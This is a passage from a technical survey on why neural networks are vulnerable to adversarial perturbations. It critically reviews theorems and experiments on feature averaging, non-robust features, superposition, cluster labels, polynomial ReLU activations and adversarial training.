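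The upper end of the range comes from the method of proof, which limits $T$ to control approximation errors that grow with $\lambda$. There is no sign that the network becomes robust afterwards. The theorem of Frei and colleagues describes gradient flow in the limit of infinite time, where the network is also fragile at order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Their result also suggests that larger starting weights wouldn't solve the problem in the long run, though they could interfere with averaging early in training. But the two theorems don't match exactly, because Frei and colleagues train both layers and Li and colleagues train only the first.

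The same difference affects the status of the conjecture. Li and colleagues prove that at any time in this range there is a constant $C>0$ for which

$$\sup_{\|x\|=\sqrt d}\big|\,C f_{\mathrm{FA}}(x)-f_{\theta^{(T)}}(x)\,\big|=o(1),$$

meaning that the trained network and a scaled averaging network agree at every point of the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, up to an error that vanishes in the limit. This settles the ReLU half of Min and Vidal's conjecture for a fixed second layer and the parameter choices above. Min and Vidal had stated it for gradient flow with both layers trainable, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

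## Is feature averaging what makes real networks fragile?

Li and colleagues argue that feature averaging is one of the main causes of fragility in deep networks. Their theorem covers only two-layer networks on artificial clusters, so the claim about deep networks rests on experiments. In their slides for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, they say only that adversarial examples "may stem from" averaged features, which is closer to what the experiments support.

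### Looking for averages in the weights

The experiments compare ten cluster centres with ten weight vectors. Each entry of a 10-by-10 matrix is the cosine of the angle between one centre and one weight vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If a neuron has learned the average of the five centres in its class, its cosine with each of them is

$$\frac{\langle \mu_i,\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\rangle}{\|\mu_i\|\,\big\|\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\big\|}=\frac{d}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{5d}}=\frac1{\sqrt5}\approx 0.45,$$

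and its cosine with the other five is 0. Averaging therefore shows up as two square blocks with entries near 0.45, and decoupling shows up as a diagonal of ones.

Li and colleagues first trained a network with ten neurons on 1,000 simulated examples from ten perpendicular clusters in 3072 dimensions. Training on two labels gave the two blocks, with nearly equal entries inside each. Training on all ten cluster labels gave a nearly diagonal matrix. Increasing the training set to 10,000 and then 50,000 examples did not remove the averaging.

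This simulation is a long way from the conditions of the theorem. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so no single run can strictly violate it, but setting the constants to 1 gives an idea of the gap:

| Quantity | Theorem, for $k=10$ | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension $d$ | at least $k^{10}=10^{10}$ | 3072 |
| Training examples $n$ | at least $k^7=10^7$ | 1000 |
| Step size $\eta$ | at most $1/d^2\approx10^{-7}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
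| Number of steps | at least $1/\eta=1000$ | 100 |
| Variance of the starting weights | at most $\eta/k^5=10^{-8}$ | $10^{-10}$ |

The simulation meets only one of these five conditions, the one on the starting weights. It also keeps the centres exactly perpendicular and the second layer fixed. Averaging still appears, which is decent evidence that the result holds outside the range of the proof and that the other four conditions are probably much stricter than they need to be. But the proof does not cover a network of this size. Taken literally, the condition $d\ge k^{10}$ allows only two clusters in 3072 dimensions, too few for any averaging, and three for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

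Li and colleagues also varied the assumptions one at a time. Averaging still occurred when they made the centres unequal in length (from 0.6 to 1.4 times the usual value) and when they halved or doubled the strength of the signal relative to the noise. It also occurred when the centres were not quite perpendicular, but this was a very mild test because they tried cosines only up to 0.009, and two random directions in 3072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018. The fragility theorem of Frei and colleagues allows much more overlap, of order $1/k$.

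Li and colleagues tried step sizes up to 0.01 and starting weights with a standard deviation up to 0.001, and concluded that feature averaging requires small values of both. A common default for that standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018 here, which is 1,800 times the value in the main simulation. So the matrices are weak evidence about networks with ordinary starting weights.

The cosines might also be misleading for such networks. By a rough estimate, the random part of each weight vector would have length 1 at the default scale, while 100 steps of training add a vector of length about 0.07. The cosines would then be close to zero even if training had added a perfect average to a neuron's random starting weights.

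### The same measurement on real images

For real images, Li and colleagues took a ResNet18 (a standard 18-layer image classifier) already trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network of 30 neurons and trained only those two layers. Each "centre" was the average output of the frozen layers over one CIFAR-10 class. For the two-label task, they merged the first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and the last five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Again, training with two labels gave a matrix with blocks, and training with ten gave a nearly diagonal one.

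However, the frozen layers had presumably learned from the usual ten labels, so their outputs already fell into ten groups before the experiment began. The experiment therefore shows what the last layers do with ten ready-made clusters, but not whether a network trained from scratch on two labels would form ten clusters at all. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since Vardan Papyan and colleagues found that late in training, the outputs of the last hidden layer bunch tightly around one mean per class. Two labels would then give two clusters in that layer, and any averaging would have to happen in earlier layers.

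Another problem with the frozen layers is that an attacker changes pixels, but the centres and weights in the matrix belong to the space of those layers' outputs. Knowing how far an output has to move doesn't tell us how large a change to the pixels will move it there.

An experiment with CLIP partly addresses the worry about ready-made clusters. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, so its clusters did not come from the CIFAR-10 labels. Li and colleagues found that its outputs for two CIFAR-10 images are much more alike when the images come from the same class, which is roughly the cluster structure in the theory. They trained a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons on these outputs and found the same two patterns.

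The way they computed these matrices is a problem, though. With two labels, they divided the 500 positive neurons into five groups, averaged the weights within each group, and then took the cosines. Suppose each neuron had learned a single centre, chosen at random. Each group of 100 would contain about 20 neurons for each of the five centres, and its average would have a cosine of about 0.45 with all of them. A perfectly decoupled network could therefore produce almost the same blocks as an averaging one. The ResNet18 result is somewhat safer, because groups of three specialised neurons would give a patchy matrix rather than an even one. The simulation avoids the problem because it has one neuron per column. Cosines for the individual CLIP neurons would show whether that network is averaging or decoupled.

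Even taken at face value, the matrices can't explain why ordinary ten-class classifiers are fragile. These classifiers are close to decoupled by this measure, yet standard training on the ten CIFAR-10 labels gives almost no robustness. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging takes more complicated forms in real networks, and that these networks may combine many local, meaningful features into one fragile feature. That could well be true, but comparing the last layers with ten known centres doesn't test it.

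The size of the effect also doesn't match the fragility of real networks. With ten clusters, the averaging network's critical radius of 17.5 is 22% of the length of a typical input, which is $\sqrt{2d}\approx78$. With $k$ clusters, the share is $1/\sqrt{2k}$. Averaging would need about 1,250 clusters to bring this down to 2%, which is closer to a change that people might not notice. Real images may contain that many distinguishable groups, but nobody has shown them in a trained network.

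These experiments make it plausible that feature averaging contributes to fragility when a single label covers distinct groups, but they do not show that it is a main cause in deep networks generally.

### Features that predict well but break easily

A rival explanation puts the blame on the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns which predict the label very well but which a tiny change can reverse. They call a function $f$ of the input a useful feature if it correlates with the label, and a robust one if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

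$$\mathbb E[y f(x)]\ge\rho>0\quad\text{(useful)},\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0\quad\text{(robust)}.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. Training for accuracy rewards any useful feature, whether robust or not.

In one experiment, they trained a network on images that look mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 image, chose a new class at random, changed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. To a person, the result might look like a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on normal test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every dog got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify normal images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The small changes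 must therefore contain real information about the classes. Gabriel Goh later found that some robust information had leaked into the randomly labelled set, but only enough to explain a small part of the accuracy.

The other experiment removes fragile features from the data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same internal representation as the original. Standard training on these images produced a network with good robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they built the images with a standard network instead, the robustness almost disappeared.

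This counts against the view that gradient descent is the main cause of fragility, because the same training method gave very different robustness on different data. In the cluster model, by contrast, every cluster centre is a robust feature, yet gradient descent still combines them into a fragile classifier. The two accounts can both be right, since the averaged direction is itself a useful, non-robust feature by the definition above. Li and colleagues present their theorem as a case where a network provably learns such a feature even though better ones exist.

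The remedies differ, however. If averaging is the problem, labels that separate the groups should help. If the data contain fragile features that predict the finer labels, a network will still use them, and training has to discourage this explicitly, as adversarial training does. Filtering the data also works, but the method above first needs an adversarially trained network, so its success doesn't show that gradient descent alone can do as well on the same data.

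Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that non-robust features explain every adversarial example, and they acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't use these features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes such "adversarial bugs" from attacks that manipulate predictive features. It reports that adversarially trained networks resist the bugs very well but lose their robustness once a perturbation is large enough to change predictive features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that non-robust features also occur outside everyday photographs.

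A more recent account, closer to feature averaging, attributes fragility to superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and activating one feature partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) finds about twice as much overlap between features in a non-robust model as in a robust one. Attacks on the non-robust model activated many overlapping features at once, unlike attacks on the robust model. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial vulnerability, using toy models and public datasets. Li and colleagues note that Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt found single neurons in CLIP that respond to several unrelated concepts and used this to generate images that fool the model.

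In both accounts an attacker adds up small effects on many features. But superposition occurs when a network has more features to represent than dimensions, whereas the averaging network in the theorem has enough neurons to give each cluster its own. More dimensions might therefore help against superposition, while Frei and colleagues proved that adding neurons doesn't help on cluster data. The comparison of overlap also doesn't show that overlap causes fragility, since adversarial training could reduce overlap and improve robustness separately.

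### Fragility left over from the start

Networks can be fragile even before training. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved in 2020 that small adversarial perturbations exist for many ReLU networks with random weights, and later work relaxed their conditions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended this to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates of ordinary size, a perturbation of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is enough. For a small colour image with $d=3072$, that is roughly 1.8% of the input's length, up to a constant factor.

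The proof relies on three facts about the random network, each of which holds with high probability. Its score at $x$ is at most some constant $a$ in size. Its gradient there has length at least some constant $C$. And the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$, so its length stays at least $2C/3$. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the score by at least

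$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a,$$

which flips its sign. Neither $a$ nor $C$ grows with $d$, but the length of the input does. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, a fixed number of layers and layers that don't widen too much.

A random network hasn't been trained, so feature averaging can't be what makes it fragile. If random initialization were the main source of fragility in practice, finer labels wouldn't address it, and training would have to remove a weakness that was there from the start. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) raises the obvious objection that people don't use random networks, then shows how part of the random initialization can survive training.

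Suppose that all the training inputs lie on a flat subspace with $\ell$ fewer dimensions than the full space. Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to a neuron's weights, so it never changes the part of the weights that points out of the subspace. That part keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. With the usual starting variance of $1/d$, if $q$ of the $m$ neurons are on for an input, the gradient in the untouched directions has length at least

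$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,\ell}{2md}}.$$

If a constant share of the neurons are on and a constant share of the directions are unused, this is also a constant. Melamed and colleagues prove that moving any input in the subspace along the same direction outside it can then change the network's classification, provided there are many more unused directions than neurons. The length of the required move is proportional to the network's score, which they estimate is at most of order $\log^2 d$ for the training examples nearest the boundary. The inputs have length of order $\sqrt d$.

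Images fit this description only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 98 of 3072 directions account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST the figures are 86 and 153. But the theorem requires the data to have no variation in the unused directions, and gradient descent can act on even a small amount.

Two remedies follow from this explanation. Melamed and colleagues show that reducing the variance of the starting weights from order $1/d$ to order $1/d^2$ shrinks the gradient in the unused directions to at most $1/\sqrt d$. An input with a score of order 1 should then withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ in those directions. A penalty on large weights also shrinks this gradient, because it multiplies the weights' component in those directions by a factor below 1 at every step. Both remedies keep the data and the architecture and add almost no computing time, so they pass all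 three tests from Section 1. But they protect only against perturbations that leave the subspace. In experiments on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made a three-layer network more robust overall but had almost no effect on its robustness to attacks within the subspace.

The simulation of Li and colleagues shows that averaging is a separate problem from leftover starting weights. Its 1,000 training inputs span at most 1,000 of the 3072 dimensions, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged along at least 2,072 directions. The starting variance of $10^{-10}$ is well below $1/d^2$, which makes those leftover weights negligible, but the neurons still average. According to the experiments above, small starting weights help produce the fragility that comes from averaging, even though they remove the fragility that comes from leftover weights.

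Training may also stop too early. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU neurons and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent does approach it. Late in training the boundary is at

$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like $\ln t$ after $t$ steps. The distance to the best boundary therefore shrinks like $1/\ln t$ for almost all starting weights. This slow rate matters less if the constant is small, which it could be when the weights start out small and balanced. But Smorodinsky and colleagues found that convergence from standard starting weights was often even slower than their bound.

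A faster optimiser would be the natural remedy here. For linear classifiers, scaling each step by the training loss provably improves the rate to $1/t$, although large steps can permanently switch off ReLU neurons in a network. A faster optimiser would not help on cluster data, because gradient flow approaches a fragile solution.

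## Can different labels or a different activation fix gradient descent?

On cluster data, gradient descent averages clusters with the same label because they all pull equally on a neuron. Giving each cluster its own label makes the pulls unequal, as does using an activation function that responds more strongly to the clusters closest to a neuron's direction. Both changes still allow training with gradients, and each provably leads to a robust classifier on cluster data, although the conditions are demanding.

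### Training on cluster labels

Li and colleagues kept the data and the two-layer design but told the learner which cluster each example came from. Their network has $k$ outputs, one per cluster, and each output has its own small group of $h$ neurons without biases:

$$f_j(x)=\frac1h\sum_{r=1}^{h}\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_{j,r},x\rangle),\qquad p_j(x)=\frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^k e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

The second formula is the softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Gradient descent minimises the average of $-\log p_j(x)$, where $j$ is the correct cluster. The yes-or-no answer is the sign of the total probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative clusters.

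The theorem has the same assumptions about dimension, sample size, step size and starting weights as the averaging theorem in Section 2. With probability approaching 1, every weight vector in group $j$ ends up close to $\lambda\mu_j/d$, where $\lambda$ is at least of order $\log k$, so the network decouples the features. The binary classifier is then right on nearly all inputs, even under perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ (the proof uses a radius of $\sqrt d/10$).

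Decoupling comes from the way the softmax makes clusters compete. For a training example from cluster $c$, the derivative of the loss with respect to output $s$ is

$$p_s(x)-1\ \text{ if } s=c,\qquad p_s(x)\ \text{ if } s\ne c.$$

An example therefore pulls the neurons of its own cluster towards itself with strength $1-p_c(x)$. It pushes away any neurons of other clusters that are active on it, even if those clusters are in the same class. With ten clusters, all probabilities start near 0.1, so the pull starts with strength near 0.9 and each push with strength near 0.1. With only two labels, examples from the four other clusters in the class would pull a cluster's neurons just as hard as its own examples do.

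The pushing soon stops, because once a neuron's inner product with another cluster's examples falls below zero, the ReLU switches off and those examples no longer affect the neuron. Its components along the other centres stay close to zero, while its component along its own centre keeps growing. Li and colleagues prove that after the first step, every neuron in group $j$ is on for all the training examples in cluster $j$, so those examples continue to affect it.

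The softmax also does the job that the biases did in the robust network of Section 2. Suppose an attacker moves an input from cluster $c$ by a distance $r$. Ignoring small errors, output $c$ stays above $\lambda(1-r/\sqrt d)$ and every other output stays below $\lambda r/\sqrt d$. The true cluster outweighs all the others combined if

$$\lambda\Big(1-\frac{2r}{\sqrt d}\Big)>\log k.$$

Exponentiation magnifies the gap between the largest output and the rest, so small changes to many outputs have little combined effect. At $r=\sqrt d/10$ the condition is $\lambda>1.25\log k$. Because $\lambda$ grows only logarithmically, the theorem requires at least order $k^8/\eta$ steps to meet this condition, compared with $1/\eta$ for averaging.

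The constant of 1/10 is pessimistic, because the inequality above allows any radius below $\sqrt d/2$ once $\lambda$ is much larger than $\log k$. A radius of $\sqrt d/10$ exceeds the averaging network's critical radius of $\sqrt{d/k}$ only when there are more than 100 clusters. It exceeds $4\sqrt{d/k}$, the attack length at which Li and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent fails, only when there are more than 1,600. Radii close to $\sqrt d/2$ lower the second threshold from 1,600 to 64 clusters.

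### Why cluster labels don't force robustness

A network can name every cluster correctly and still be fragile. Li and colleagues give an example with one neuron per output:

$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\Big\langle \mu_j+\sum_{l\ \text{in the class of}\ j}\mu_l,\ x\Big\rangle\Big).$$

For an input from cluster $j$, output $j$ is about $2d$, the other outputs in the same class are about $d$, and the outputs in the opposite class are near zero. The largest output is always the right one, and the training loss is exponentially small in $d$. However, each weight vector contains the sum of all the centres in its class. A perturbation against $S$, the difference between the two classes' summed centres, therefore lowers every output in the correct class and raises every output in the wrong one, as it does in the averaging network. For balanced classes, the critical radius at a cluster centre is about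 $2\sqrt{d/(k+6)}$. With $d=3072$, where the ceiling is 39.2, the radius is a reasonable 27.7 for ten clusters but only 10.8 for a hundred.

The cluster labels therefore don't rule out this fragile network or others like it. Gradient descent avoids these networks because it starts near zero, where the pushes between clusters prevent the shared component from forming. If it started at the fragile network, it would hardly move, since the gradient there is about as small as the loss. So the positive result depends on implicit bias just as much as the negative one does, and it applies only when the starting weights are very small.

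### Ten labels against two

Li and colleagues also compared the two kinds of labels in experiments on the simulated clusters from Section 3 and two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on the images. The two labels were odd and even for MNIST, and the merged classes from Section 3 for CIFAR-10. The ten-label networks learned the usual ten classes, and Li and colleagues then converted their outputs into a binary answer. They attacked all the networks with PGD over a range of Euclidean radii.

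On all three datasets, the networks trained on ten labels kept higher robust accuracy as the radius grew. The same was true on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attack limited the change to each pixel instead. These results are better evidence about real networks than the weight matrices in Section 3, because they measure robustness to changes in the pixels and don't rely on frozen layers already trained on ten labels.

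In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues converted the outputs to a binary answer differently than in the theorem. They took the outputs before the softmax, added the five positive ones and subtracted the five negative ones. Without the exponentials, small changes to several outputs accumulate again. For a perfectly decoupled network with ten clusters in 3072 dimensions, this score has a critical radius of 22.6, compared with 17.5 for the averaging network and a limit of 39.2 for the softmax version as $\lambda$ grows. The simulation therefore probably understates how much the cluster labels help.

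The comparison on images doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement. Ten labels might stop the network from averaging, but they might also lead it to learn different features in every layer. The improvement is also relative to a very fragile baseline, since ordinary ten-label training on CIFAR-10 gives almost no robustness.

Li and colleagues see further support in work on part-based models by Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) and Xiao Li and colleagues (2024). These models first recognise an object's parts, then use them to classify the object. They learn the parts from training images in which people have marked them. These richer annotations improved robustness without extra images or larger models. This fits the idea that more detailed supervision helps. However, it is not a close test of the theory, because marking every part gives the learner far more information than naming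 a subgroup does.

### An activation that favours the nearest cluster

Min and Vidal left the labels alone and changed the neurons. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, network is

$$f_p(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_j,x\rangle)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p=1$ this is an ordinary ReLU network. For an input of length 1, each neuron's output before the factor $v_j$ equals

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\,\cos^{p-1}(w_j,x),$$

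where $\cos(w_j,x)$ is the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the input. The extra factor is 1 when the two point the same way and shrinks as the angle between them grows. A neuron that points at the average of five perpendicular centres has a cosine of about 0.45 with each of them, so with $p=3$ its response to each is only a fifth of what a ReLU neuron would give. A neuron that points straight at one centre loses nothing.

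The factor also changes where neurons turn early in training. Section 2 described how a ReLU neuron turns towards the sum of all the centres for which it is on, each with equal weight. In a pReLU network the weights become unequal, and a positive neuron turns towards

$$\sum_{j:\ \langle\mu_j,w\rangle>0} y_j\cos^{p-1}(\mu_j,w)\,\mu_j.$$

Suppose a neuron lies between two positive centres, 40 degrees from one and 50 degrees from the other. With $p=1$, both centres pull equally and the neuron turns towards the midpoint at 45 degrees. With $p=3$, the pulls have weights of 0.59 and 0.41, and their sum points 35 degrees from the nearer centre, so the neuron turns towards that centre. With $p=2$, the neuron doesn't turn, because the combined pull is in the direction it already points. The change from averaging to decoupling therefore happens at $p=2$.

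Min and Vidal proved that if the training inputs are exactly the cluster centres and $p\ge3$, then while the weights are still small, a positive neuron near the average direction moves away from it, and one near a single positive centre moves closer to that centre. They also warn against making $p$ too large, because a neuron then gives almost no output and receives almost no gradient unless it already lines up with an input.

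### How robust the two target networks are

Their robustness theorem concerns two networks that they wrote down by hand. One is the averaging network, and the other has one pReLU neuron per cluster:

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{j\in J_+}\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle\mu_j,x\rangle)^p-\sum_{j\in J_-}\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle\mu_j,x\rangle)^p.$$

Min and Vidal scale the data so that every centre has length 1. In high dimensions, the critical radius is $1/\sqrt k$ for the averaging network and $\sqrt2/2$ for $F^{(p)}$ with $p\ge2$. Multiplying by $\sqrt d$ gives the familiar $\sqrt{d/k}$ and the ceiling $\sqrt{d/2}$. The theorem doesn't show that training finds either network.

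The condition $p\ge2$ comes from considering an attacker who starts at a positive centre, lowers the inner product with that centre from 1 to $1-a$, and raises the inner products with $m$ negative centres from 0 to $b$. The distance moved is $\sqrt{a^2+mb^2}$, and the label flips once $mb^p\ge(1-a)^p$. With $p=1$, the shortest attack spreads the change over all the negative centres and moves only $1/\sqrt{m+1}$. Spreading the change doesn't shorten the attack when $p=2$, and makes it longer when $p>2$. So for $p\ge2$, a shortest attack goes halfway to a single negative centre, a distance of $\sqrt2/2$.

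The table shows how much this helps when $d=3072$ and each class has the same number of clusters. The radii are for an attack that starts at a cluster centre.

| Network | Critical radius | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $\sqrt{d/k}$ | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, no biases | $\sqrt{2d/(k+2)}$ | 22.6 | 7.8 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, biases of $-d/2$ | $\sqrt d/2$ | 27.7 | 27.7 |
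| One pReLU neuron per cluster, $p\ge2$ | $\sqrt{d/2}$ | 39.2 | 39.2 |

The second network has learned the individual centres perfectly, yet with a hundred clusters it is only about 40% more robust than the averaging network. Besides learning the centres, a network needs biases, a power or a softmax to stop small responses from adding up.

### A proof that training finds the pReLU network

Their 2024 paper conjectured that gradient flow reaches something close to $F^{(p)}$. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved this for $p>2$. GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, the cluster data used throughout. The training uses the original binary labels and no adversarial examples.

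Let $\alpha$ be the typical length of the noise relative to a cluster centre. If $\alpha$ is small enough, then after a time of order $\log(1/\alpha)$ the trained network differs from $F^{(p)}$ by at most about $\alpha^2$ everywhere on the unit sphere, ignoring logarithms. The network then resists nearly all attacks up to a radius of $\sqrt2/2$ minus a term of order $\alpha^{2/p}$. As the noise shrinks, this radius approaches the maximum any classifier can achieve.

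The proof follows the two phases from Section 2. In the first, each neuron turns towards the centre closest to its starting direction. The cosine $c$ between the neuron and that centre grows at a rate of at least roughly $c^{p-1}(1-c^2)$, up to noise. In the second phase, the sum $z$ of the squared weight norms of the neurons that have settled on one cluster approximately follows $dz/dt=(1-z)z$. This sum levels off at 1 for every cluster, so all the clusters end up with equal weight in the final network.

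Several conditions limit what the theorem covers.

- **Noise.** Li and colleagues used noise as long as the centres, so $\alpha=1$. Here $\alpha$ must be small. With $p=3$, and with all the hidden constants set to 1, the robustness guarantee says something only for $\alpha$ below about 0.07.
- **Loss and data.** The proof uses the squared error instead of the logistic loss, and every cluster must supply exactly the same number of examples. Min and Vidal say that their analysis of the turning phase carries over to the logistic loss, but that the growth phase is harder to handle.
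- **Size of the starting weights.** The scale must be of order $\alpha^{8k}$. For $\alpha=0.1$ and ten clusters that is $10^{-80}$, while their simulations start from about $10^{-7}$.
- **Direction of the starting weights.** Each cluster needs at least one neuron that starts clearly closer to its centre than to any other centre in the class, and no neuron may start close to the dividing line between two clusters.

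The last condition is the most serious. It requires some neurons to start with a cosine to their centre that doesn't shrink as the dimension $d$ grows. Min and Vidal acknowledge that random weights don't satisfy this, since their cosine is typically only about $1/\sqrt d$. Choosing weights that do requires some knowledge of where the clusters are, which is what the network is supposed to learn. Which cluster a randomly started neuron joins depends on the particular training examples, and Min and Vidal have no technique for following this early stage of training.

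In simulations the condition seems unnecessary. A pReLU network with $p=3$, trained on 5,000 examples from ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions with $\alpha=0.1$, came close to $F^{(3)}$ both from random starting weights and from weights nudged towards the centres, though it took longer from random weights. The growth rate above may explain the difference, because when $p=3$ and $c$ starts around $1/\sqrt d$, reaching a sizeable cosine takes a time of order $\sqrt d$.

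Further simulations used twenty clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all failed to become robust, whereas a pReLU network with $p=3$ came close to the upper limit on robustness. Without pReLU's division by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$, a network that cubes the ReLU can represent exactly the same functions, but gradient descent did not find a robust one. The pReLU network also failed when the starting weights had a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.0001. All of these networks classified every training example correctly, so the differences in robustness come from which solution training reached.

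### Polynomial ReLU on real images

The 2024 image experiments used much more ordinary training. Min and Vidal trained a two-layer network of 500 neurons to tell odd from even MNIST digits, using standard starting weights and Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. They first subtracted the average image and rescaled every input to length 1, because a high power makes the outputs explode or vanish when input lengths vary. Robust accuracy rose with $p$ under a strong gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by only a limited amount. Accuracy on unchanged images was slightly better than with ReLU.

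However, the neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal found that the hidden layer's outputs varied more across images when $p$ was larger, and conjectured that this explains the robustness. They also trained networks to recognise all ten digits, a task where no label combines subgroups like those in the theory, and pReLU networks were again much more robust than ReLU networks. So pReLU seems to help for some reason beyond separating clusters that share a label.

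A further experiment used Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, merged into ten arbitrary groups. The photographs passed through a ResNet152 already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and only a pReLU network of 2,000 neurons was trained on its outputs. Higher powers again gave better accuracy and more robustness. As with the frozen networks in Section 3, the clusters existed before this training began, so the result doesn't show that a whole network would learn them from the merged labels.

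With this kind of activation, a high power also makes a neuron's response very flat when the input points elsewhere, so an attack that follows gradients can miss a damaging perturbation that exists. Min and Vidal tried several types of attack on the ten-digit task, so this is less of a worry there.

### Do these remedies pass the three tests?

As noted in Section 1, cluster labels add information to the training data and the pReLU network is a different network, so neither remedy passes all three tests. Training on cluster labels also changes the network slightly, from one output to $k$. The running time is polynomial but hardly practical, because even with the largest step size that the theorem allows, the minimum number of steps is of order $k^{28}$.

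The pReLU network theorem concerns gradient flow, so it doesn't bound the number of steps a real training run would need. The proof also depends on neurons starting near the right centres, so it doesn't fully establish that the binary-labelled data are enough, though the simulations suggest they are.

### Finding the clusters without labels

In the model, the cluster labels are easy to reconstruct. The inner product of two examples is about $d$ if they come from the same cluster and near zero if they don't, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{3d}$ in both cases. For $d=3072$ this standard deviation is 96, so a cut-off at $d/2=1536$ is 16 standard deviations from either value. Grouping examples whose inner product exceeds the cut-off recovers the clusters with near certainty, in only about $n^2d$ operations.

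A learner could then give each group an arbitrary name, train on those names, and use the binary labels to decide which groups are positive. Under the assumptions of Li and colleagues, the chance of even one mistake in the grouping approaches zero, so their theorem applies to the reconstructed labels. Even more simply, the learner could average the examples in each group and use the averages as weight vectors in a ReLU network with biases of $-d/2$. This produces almost exactly the robust network from Section 2 in polynomial time, using the same data and architecture.

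For this family of distributions, then, an algorithm passes all three tests. It doesn't satisfactorily solve the general problem, because its designer has to know in advance that the data form well-separated clusters. Two photographs of dogs, for example, needn't have similar pixels. The outputs of a pretrained model such as CLIP do cluster by class, but this clustering doesn't limit how far a small change to the pixels can move them.

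A more general approach would let training discover the groups. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that this can work for a mixture of experts, a network made of several sub-networks and a component that selects which of them handle each input. The proof shows that some alignments between neurons and cluster directions grow during training while the others stay small. This approach again changes the network. Detecting clusters also doesn't guarantee robustness, since the fragile network names every cluster correctly.

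Adversarial training may be able to find the clusters without a new architecture. Li and colleagues tried it on their simulated data with binary labels, using a wider ReLU network because adversarial training needed the extra neurons. The weights tended to align with individual cluster centres, though less clearly than with cluster labels. The network was much more robust than one trained in the ordinary way, but slightly less robust than the one trained on cluster labels. The best training radius they found was 40, just above the 39.2 at which no classifier can be robust on this data.

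## What does adversarial training provably gain in the simplest models?

Adversarial training is hard to analyse in a neural network, partly because the inner maximisation usually can't be solved exactly. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst perturbation, so researchers have been able to prove which classifier adversarial training converges to and roughly how long it takes. Adversarial training can improve on gradient descent by reaching a more robust classifier or by reaching a good one sooner, depending on the norm that limits the perturbation.

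### The worst perturbation as a penalty

A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $\langle w,x\rangle$ and predicts its sign. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most $c$. The best attack is the one on the digits in Section 1, which here lowers the correct label's score by $c\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The inner maximisation of the logistic loss therefore has a closed form:

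$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le c}\log\big(1+e^{-y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle}\big)=\log\big(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle+c\|w\|_1}\big).$$

If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the penalty is $c\|w\|_2$ instead.

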